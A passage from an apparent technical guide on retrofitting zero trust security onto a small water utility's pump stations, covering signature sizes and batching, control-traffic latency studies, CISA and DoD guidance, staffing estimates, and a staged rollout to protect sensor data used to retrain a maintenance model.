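The utility's 172.8 million daily readings take up about 2.8 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The table shows how much signatures would add to that total, depending on how often the 20 gateways signed. It compares an ordinary 64-byte signature with the 2,420-byte signature of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's quantum-resistant method.

| Each gateway signs | Signatures a day | Added with 64-byte signatures | Added with ML-DSA-44 | Most readings left unsigned if a gateway fails |
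|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 172.8 million | 11 GB | 418 GB | 1 |
| Every second | 1.7 million | 111 MB | 4.2 GB | 100 |
| Every minute | 28,800 | 1.8 MB | 70 MB | 6,000 |
| Every hour | 480 | 31 KB | 1.2 MB | 360,000 |

An ML-DSA-44 signature is about 150 times the size of the reading it protects. A station now sends about 13 kilobits a second, which an old cellular modem can carry. If its gateway signed every reading with ML-DSA-44, it would have to send almost 2 megabits a second. Over three years, the utility would accumulate about 458 terabytes of signatures, compared with 3 terabytes of readings. If cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the utility would then pay about $60 a month to store the readings and about $9,200 a month to store the signatures.

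The gateway's security chip may be a tighter limit than the network. If the chip needs a tenth of a second for each signature, it can make only ten a second, too few to sign each of the 100 readings a station produces every second. With one signature a minute, the chip is idle almost all the time. The gateway still has to compute about 12,000 hashes a minute for the hash tree, which a small industrial computer can probably do in a second or less.

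The feature-building job also has to check the signatures. A processor core that checks 10,000 signatures per second needs three seconds for a day of signed one-minute batches and almost five hours for a day of individually signed readings.

Batching delays verification of each reading until its batch is complete, so a signature made once a minute can't protect a command that must take effect immediately. If the gateway loses power, up to 6,000 readings remain unsigned. The gateway can save them to disk and sign them after it restarts, but someone with access to the cabinet could change them first.

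One damaged reading also invalidates the signature on the whole batch. To find the damaged reading, the receiver would need the hashes of all 6,000 readings, which total 192 kilobytes, twice the size of the readings. Asking the gateway to resend the whole minute of readings transfers less data.

Signing once a minute is a reasonable compromise. Signing once an hour with ML-DSA-44 would cut daily traffic by only about 2.5%, but a gateway failure could leave 60 times as many readings unsigned.

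### Connections and logs

With quantum-resistant certificates, opening connections can use more data than signing batches. Each side of a new connection sends a certificate, which contains a 1,312-byte public key and the certificate authority's 2,420-byte signature. Each side also sends its own signature to prove that it holds the private key. Together, the two sides send at least 12 kilobytes.

If the gateways opened a new connection for every batch, they would add about 354 megabytes of traffic a day, five times as much as the batch signatures. Opening one connection an hour would add only about 6 megabytes a day. But a gateway that the utility had just withdrawn could then stay connected for up to an hour, unless the policy administrator also told the enforcement point to close the connection.

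Logs may also take up more storage than the signatures. If the historian, the buffer server, the receiving service and the feature-building job each wrote one kilobyte about every batch, the logs would grow by 115 megabytes a day, or about 42 gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte, a year of logs would cost less than a dollar a month to store. Paying someone to read them would cost more.

### Control traffic and its deadlines

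A few milliseconds can matter when a message controls equipment. A substation protection message, for example, has a three-millisecond limit that includes the time taken by any security check.

*Secure Links* (2021) measured the average time of 100 exchanges between two small industrial controllers. With encryption, an exchange took 4.90 milliseconds using TLS and 3.34 using a lightweight cryptographic library. With checks on the sender and content but no encryption, the times fell to 3.03 milliseconds for TLS and 1.87 for the lightweight library. With encryption, TLS took 47% longer than the lightweight library. The paper reports this overhead as 32%, which is the share of time the library saved.

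A substation message with a three-millisecond limit would arrive late even under TLS without encryption. The lightweight library would leave about one millisecond of that limit for everything else. Dropping encryption from TLS saved about 1.9 milliseconds, which supports CISA's advice to put signing first. These times are averages, but a control engineer has to plan for the slowest message.

*Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) reports a more recent test that also covers the slowest messages. The researchers built a control chain in which a wireless sensor sent values to a gateway over IO-Link Wireless, a short-range radio system for machines, and the gateway passed them to a controller over OPC UA. They recorded 10,000 cycles in each configuration, in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running.

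The researchers were studying a draft European standard, prEN 50742, that requires cryptographic protection for machine safety messages. They first added safety checks, which detect lost or damaged messages, and then cryptography. The table gives average delay in milliseconds, with the longest in brackets.

| Link | No safety checks or cryptography | Safety checks | Safety checks and strongest cryptography |
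|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor to gateway | 1.50 (2.70) | 1.50 (2.70) | 1.86 (2.90) |
| Gateway to controller, Ethernet | 1.78 (6.47) | 4.29 (8.27) | 4.12 (9.80) |
| Gateway to controller, Wi-Fi 6 | 3.23 (76.76) | 5.47 (85.85) | 5.45 (76.81) |
| Gateway to controller, private 5G | 15.36 (29.53) | 27.02 (52.37) | 30.88 (59.44) |

Most of the extra delay on the way to the controller comes from the safety checks, which need a request and a reply in every cycle. Cryptography added 0.36 milliseconds on the sensor link, about 3.9 milliseconds on 5G, and no measurable delay on Ethernet or Wi-Fi.

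The choice of network mattered more than the cryptography. Safety equipment uses a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. A 65-millisecond watchdog would never have stopped the machine on the 5G link but would have on Wi-Fi, although the average Wi-Fi message arrived much sooner.

Cryptography had a larger effect on how many sensors could share the radio. The wireless system carries up to eight small sensors on each track, a group of devices that share one radio schedule. Safety checks made each message longer and cut the number to four, and adding a four-byte authentication code cut it to two. A station with 100 such sensors would need 13 tracks without either addition and 50 with both.

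The pump utility would probably lose much less capacity. Its sensors report once a second, compared with the five-millisecond cycle Beuster and colleagues used, so many more sensors could take turns. Sensors that only feed a monitoring system also don't need the safety checks that caused the drop from eight to four.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Researchers Rethink Cybersecurity for Modern Defense* describes the same tension in aircraft. In late 2024, a US Air Force office asked the institute how to adapt zero trust to weapon systems, and researchers there mapped zero trust principles to the tradeoffs engineers would face. Chris Alberts, a principal engineer at the institute, warned that authentication and encryption can slow a system with very precise timing requirements, perhaps enough to make a mission fail. Controls that suit a plane parked for maintenance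 may be too slow or restrictive in flight.

A utility could require a second person's approval to reprogram a pumping station's controller on an ordinary day and waive it during a flood. An attacker might wait for a flood, so the waiver should apply only to operators physically inside the control center.

### Keeping the signer out of the control path

The control loop at a pumping station runs inside the local controller, so a signing gateway can't delay it. The gateway could still delay the readings on the operators' screens if it held each one until the end of the minute.

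The gateway can avoid delaying readings by forwarding each one to the control center immediately and adding a copy to the batch for signing. If the signing program crashes, the operators still receive every reading, and the utility loses only the signed copy. The gateway should therefore run signing as a separate program with limits on memory and processor time.

If the utility wraps an old protocol, the immediate reading still has to pass through a secure connection. Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0*, measured this for SigmaServer, a program that represents insecure devices to the rest of the plant through OPC UA. Their test network imitated a plastics factory and included a small computer that simulated a Modbus temperature controller.

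The end-to-end delay was less than 2.6 milliseconds. SigmaServer used 6 to 19 mebibytes of memory, compared with 105 to 115 for a sample server from the OPC Foundation, the body that maintains the protocol. Its processor use was slightly higher than the sample server's, at 0.75% to 3.16%. An older gateway could probably run such a program, and a delay of 2.6 milliseconds matters little for a pump reading that arrives once a second.

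This kind of server can also reduce the load on old controllers, some of which can handle only a few connections at a time. The server needs just one connection to each device, however many other systems use the data. Sain and colleagues found no published product or design of this type that focused on security, so a utility that buys an ordinary protocol converter may have to add security features itself.

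### Delay in training exports

Training data can tolerate hours of delay. The last batch of the week leaves the gateway just after midnight on Saturday and has two hours to reach the cloud before the retraining job starts.

Small delays can still add up if engineers put a check in the wrong place. Resending a full day's 28,800 batches through a slow data diode takes about 37 minutes. If the policy engine also takes a tenth of a second to approve each batch separately, the approvals alone take 48 minutes. That is about the extra delay measured in Stodt's test. Approving the whole nightly transfer once avoids the problem, and the receiving service still checks every signature.

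How much trusted hardware slows a job depends on the processor and the software, so the utility should time its own feature-building job on an ordinary server and on a protected one. If the weekly job takes 40 minutes on the ordinary server and an hour on the protected one, the utility pays for 20 more minutes of server time a week. The staff time to approve a new hash after every software update would cost more.

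### Inventory and equipment

A retrofit starts with an inventory of what the plant contains. In its April guide, CISA warns that installing an OT inventory tool on every part of the network may be "cost prohibitive" and suggests placing monitoring sensors on the largest or most important parts. Ordinary active scans, which send test messages to every address, can knock older devices offline, so most OT tools only monitor existing traffic.

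All the readings from the water utility's stations pass through the control center, so one listening device there would reveal every gateway and most of the systems that communicate with them. It would miss equipment that communicates only within a station. Technicians could record that equipment on a checklist during their normal visits, which would take only an extra hour or so at each station. CISA maintains an open-source monitoring tool, Malcolm, that decodes common industrial protocols, so the utility may not need to buy one.

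Much industrial equipment can't use the newer protocols. Daryl Haegley, who works on control-system security for the US Air Force and Space Force, said that more than 70% of OT systems remain serial-based, according to MeriTalk. A serial cable can't carry an ordinary TLS connection, so these systems need a gateway or a replacement.

Replacing everything at once is rarely affordable, so CISA's April guide recommends phasing out insecure equipment through normal purchasing. If each of the utility's 20 controllers lasts 15 years, it would replace one or two a year, and the last of today's controllers would remain until about 2041. Gateways therefore have to cover the old controllers for most of that time.

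### Outages, reviews and warranties

CISA recommends a change process for plants that includes five reviews. The operational review may require an outage request. Another review covers limits on size, weight, power and materials, which can rule out a new gateway in a small cabinet or at a solar-powered station.

Reviewing the gateways can take more time than installing them. If five reviewers each spend two hours on each of the 20 gateways, the reviews take 200 hours. If they each spend four hours on one standard design and then half an hour on what is different at each station, the reviews take 70 hours. The utility should therefore install the same gateway model with the same settings at every station, even if a cheaper model would do at some of them.

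Taking station 7's gateway offline for an hour loses 360,000 readings from the training data, only 0.03% of the week's total. But the operators can't see the station's pressure during that hour, so a technician should watch the local display. The utility can schedule the change during planned pump maintenance, when someone is already on site.

Later software updates need testing too. CISA considers a separate test environment ideal but says it may be too expensive, and it advises asking vendors how they test their patches. The utility can't afford a copy of a pumping station, but it can keep a spare gateway and controller on a bench. Testing there would catch an update that stops the gateway from starting or reading the controller. The spare gateway could also replace one destroyed by lightning.

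Warranties limit where the new software can run. According to CISA, security programs installed on OT devices need extensive compatibility tests and can affect warranties, and many vendors restrict such changes unless the buyer negotiates permission beforehand. The signing program is therefore safest on a gateway that the utility owns. The next contract for controllers should state which security features the utility may turn on without losing support.

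### When a security tool causes the outage

New security software can fail in ways that the old system couldn't. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. EPRI, a US research institute for the electric power industry, cites the incident as a warning, because customers trying to reduce their cyber risk had unintentionally added new ways for their systems to fail.

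The pump utility would face a smaller version of this risk with its 20 identical gateways. If a bad update reached all of them in one night, the operators could not monitor any station. Updating one gateway first, three more a week later and the rest after another week would limit the damage. It would also delay security fixes by up to two weeks, so the utility needs a faster procedure for flaws that attackers are already using.

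Operators also need a way to bypass the new protection. The Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* calls for an emergency mechanism that returns devices to insecure protocols when the mission requires it, with other controls to prevent misuse. At the utility, a key switch in the locked cabinet could reconnect the controller directly to the control center. The system should then hold that station's data, as it does after any use of the emergency account.

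### Certificates and staff

The staff time needed for certificates depends mostly on how many devices have them. If a manual renewal takes three hours, including travel and records, the 20 gateways need 60 hours a year with one-year certificates. Giving each of the 2,000 sensors a certificate would take another 6,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. Automatic renewal removes most of this work, but staff still have to handle failed renewals. This is a good reason to issue certificates no further than the gateways until sensors can renew their own reliably.

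The table gives a rough estimate of the utility's regular staff work after installation. The hours are assumptions, but the schedule for reviewing and testing the incident plan is the minimum in CISA's guide.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Updating 20 gateways four times a year, 1.5 hours each | 120 |
| Reviewing held data for an hour a week | 52 |
| Annual incident exercise, six people for a day | 48 |
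| Quarterly review of the incident plan, three people for two hours | 24 |
| Fixing four failed certificate renewals, four hours each | 16 |
| **Total** | **260** |

That is an eighth of a full-time job, and a utility can't easily hire someone who understands both pumps and certificates for so few hours. CISA says people who know both fields help avoid accidental disruptions, and it prioritizes remote access and emergency overrides. An office security specialist might block a connection that keeps a tank from overflowing. A plant engineer might leave a connection open because it has never caused trouble. Training an existing engineer in the other field would help, and several small utilities could share a specialist.

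In ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust AI and Cyber Defense in Federal Environments* (2026), practitioners agreed that no single zero trust solution exists. Agencies have to combine identity systems, device protection, segmentation and monitoring, usually by adding them to older systems. The estimate above excludes the time needed to make these tools work together, which could easily exceed the time spent on certificates.

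### The scale of government programs

The Department of War's guidance for OT lists 105 activities. Of these, 84 belong to the target level, the minimum for protection against known threats, and 21 to the advanced level. At least ten of the target activities involve buying a tool, such as one for managing privileged accounts, monitoring configurations or labeling data.

Nineteen activities are about data, and eight deal with leak prevention or rights management. None of the 19 requires signed sensor readings or an admission check before training, so an organization could complete them all and still train a model on altered readings.

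The activities can't all be done in the order listed because some of the dependencies in the department's table form a circle. Issuing certificates to devices comes after device configuration management, which depends on a device management tool. The tool depends on rules for outside equipment, those rules depend on blocking unauthorized devices by default, and blocking depends on issuing certificates. A team can break the circle by giving certificates to a few devices first. System owners can also leave out an activity that doesn't apply if they document the reason, which would shorten the list for a small plant.

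The 2027 deadline in the Department of Defense's *ZT Execution Roadmap* covers only IT. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, the OT guidance sets no deadline. Resnick (2025), of the department's zero trust office, gave fiscal years 2030 and 2033 in slides as "notional" dates for OT, apparently for the target and advanced levels.

Progress on the wider program has been slow. Fifty-eight parts of the department had together completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's undated article *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The DoD Inspector General (2025) assessed 11 of 45 implementation plans and found that only seven contained all the required elements. Some officials said they first had to identify all their IT assets. Taking inventory can therefore delay a large organization before it spends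 anything on policy engines.

NIST's practice guide SP 1800-35, completed in June 2025 after about four years of work, describes 19 example zero trust architectures that NIST and 24 technology companies built for ordinary business networks. The guide can help a utility connect commercial products for its cloud jobs, but the examples don't include 20-year-old pump controllers.

None of this gives the utility a price for the whole route from sensor to model, so it has to make its own estimate. The Department of War's list has no cost figures, and CISA's guide names likely expenses without estimating them. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defense research program, is funding a demonstration of zero trust for military microgrids, which are small local power networks. It plans to evaluate the cost-benefit ratio, and the results could help, although a microgrid doesn't have a pipeline that feeds a training job.

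### A rollout order for the pump utility

The utility should start with the steps that reduce the most risk per day of work. The effort estimates in the table are rough assumptions for two engineers who already know the plant.

| Step | Effort in person-days | Plant outage | Main risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make an inventory, remove devices from the open internet and change default passwords | 15 | Rarely | Outsiders who control pumps directly |
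| 2. Put contractors behind a jump host with a second factor | 10 | No | A stolen contractor password |
| 3. Separate the four rights over cloud data and block overwriting | 10 | No | A compromised or faulty cloud job |
| 4. Hash each day's raw export and send the hash to an outside auditor | 5 | No | Changes to the data after export |
| 5. Sign batches at the 20 gateways | 50 | About an hour at each station | Changes between the gateway and the export |
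| 6. Add physical checks and a reference dataset | 40 | No | False readings from genuine devices |
| 7. Enforce the admission check | 15 | No | Training on data that failed a check |
| 8. Replace controllers, and consider a data diode and trusted hardware | Spread over years | Yes | Attacks that get past the earlier steps |

Steps 1 to 4 take 40 person-days, about 28% of the 145 days for the first seven steps. They cover the stolen password, the over-privileged job and part of the problem of altered historian data. They need no new equipment at the pumps.

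A rough calculation shows why securing the contractor's login comes before signing readings. Suppose a stolen password has a 10% chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage, and the jump host cuts that chance to 2%. Ten days of work on the jump host then avoid an expected loss of $40,000 a year, or $4,000 per day of work. Suppose altered readings have a 1% chance each year of causing $200,000 of damage, and signing cuts that chance to 0.2%. Fifty days of work on signing then avoid $1,600 a year, or $32 per day of work. These numbers are guesses, but the first result is 125 times the second, so even a large error would not change the order.

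If those guesses are right, signing wouldn't pay for itself for a long time. A small utility whose model only advises a maintenance planner could reasonably complete the first four steps, add the simplest physical checks and postpone the rest. Signing becomes more valuable if the model starts to control pumps or the utility sells its data to a vendor. The calculation also excludes the time that signatures save after a break-in, as in the June recall at station 7.

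Nobody can add trustworthy signatures or hashes to old readings later, so the daily hash in step 4 is worth starting immediately, although it can't reveal earlier changes in the historian. The utility can then add gateways gradually, starting at a station with a standby pump, where a mistake would do little harm, and continuing with the stations whose pumps fail most often.

### Monitoring before enforcement

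The gateways and the admission check should run for a while without blocking anything. The Department of War's list and the NSA's guidance on data both prescribe this for leak prevention tools. EPRI's *ZT4OT Zero Trust for Operational Technology* (2026) includes a deployment model that moves from passive to active.

In this mode, the admission check records which files it would have held, and the retraining job uses them anyway. Suppose it would have held 40 of the 140 files in the first week. The engineers might find that 35 of them came from five stations whose certificates listed the wrong sensors because of a technician's typing error. An active check would have kept those 35 files, a quarter of the week's total, out of training.

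An eight-week trial is probably long enough for most mistakes to appear, but some events won't happen in that time unless the engineers cause them. A gateway that renews its one-year certificate after eight months would first do so long after the trial, so the engineers should force an early renewal at two or three stations. They should also disconnect a radio link for a few hours, replace a sensor and restore an old batch from a backup.

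CISA advises that monitoring tools learn a plant's normal behavior over a period that includes all of its operating modes. A water utility whose tools learned only from winter data would get false alarms on the first hot weekend, so its checks on physical behavior may need a full year of data before anyone relies on them without review.

The trial also leaves the utility exposed, because the check doesn't yet block an attacker's data from entering training. The utility can safely enforce some rules from the first day. For example, the storage can refuse all requests to overwrite the raw archive, because no legitimate program needs to. After the eight weeks, the utility can start rejecting batches with invalid signatures, which have few innocent explanations once the gateways work properly. It can wait to reject expired certificates until renewals have run smoothly for some months.

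Each rule needs its own switch between recording and blocking. If a new gateway model produces signatures that the check wrongly rejects, an engineer can return that rule to recording while the others stay active. The switch could also let bad data into training, so both engineers should have to approve each change, and the system should return to blocking automatically after a week.
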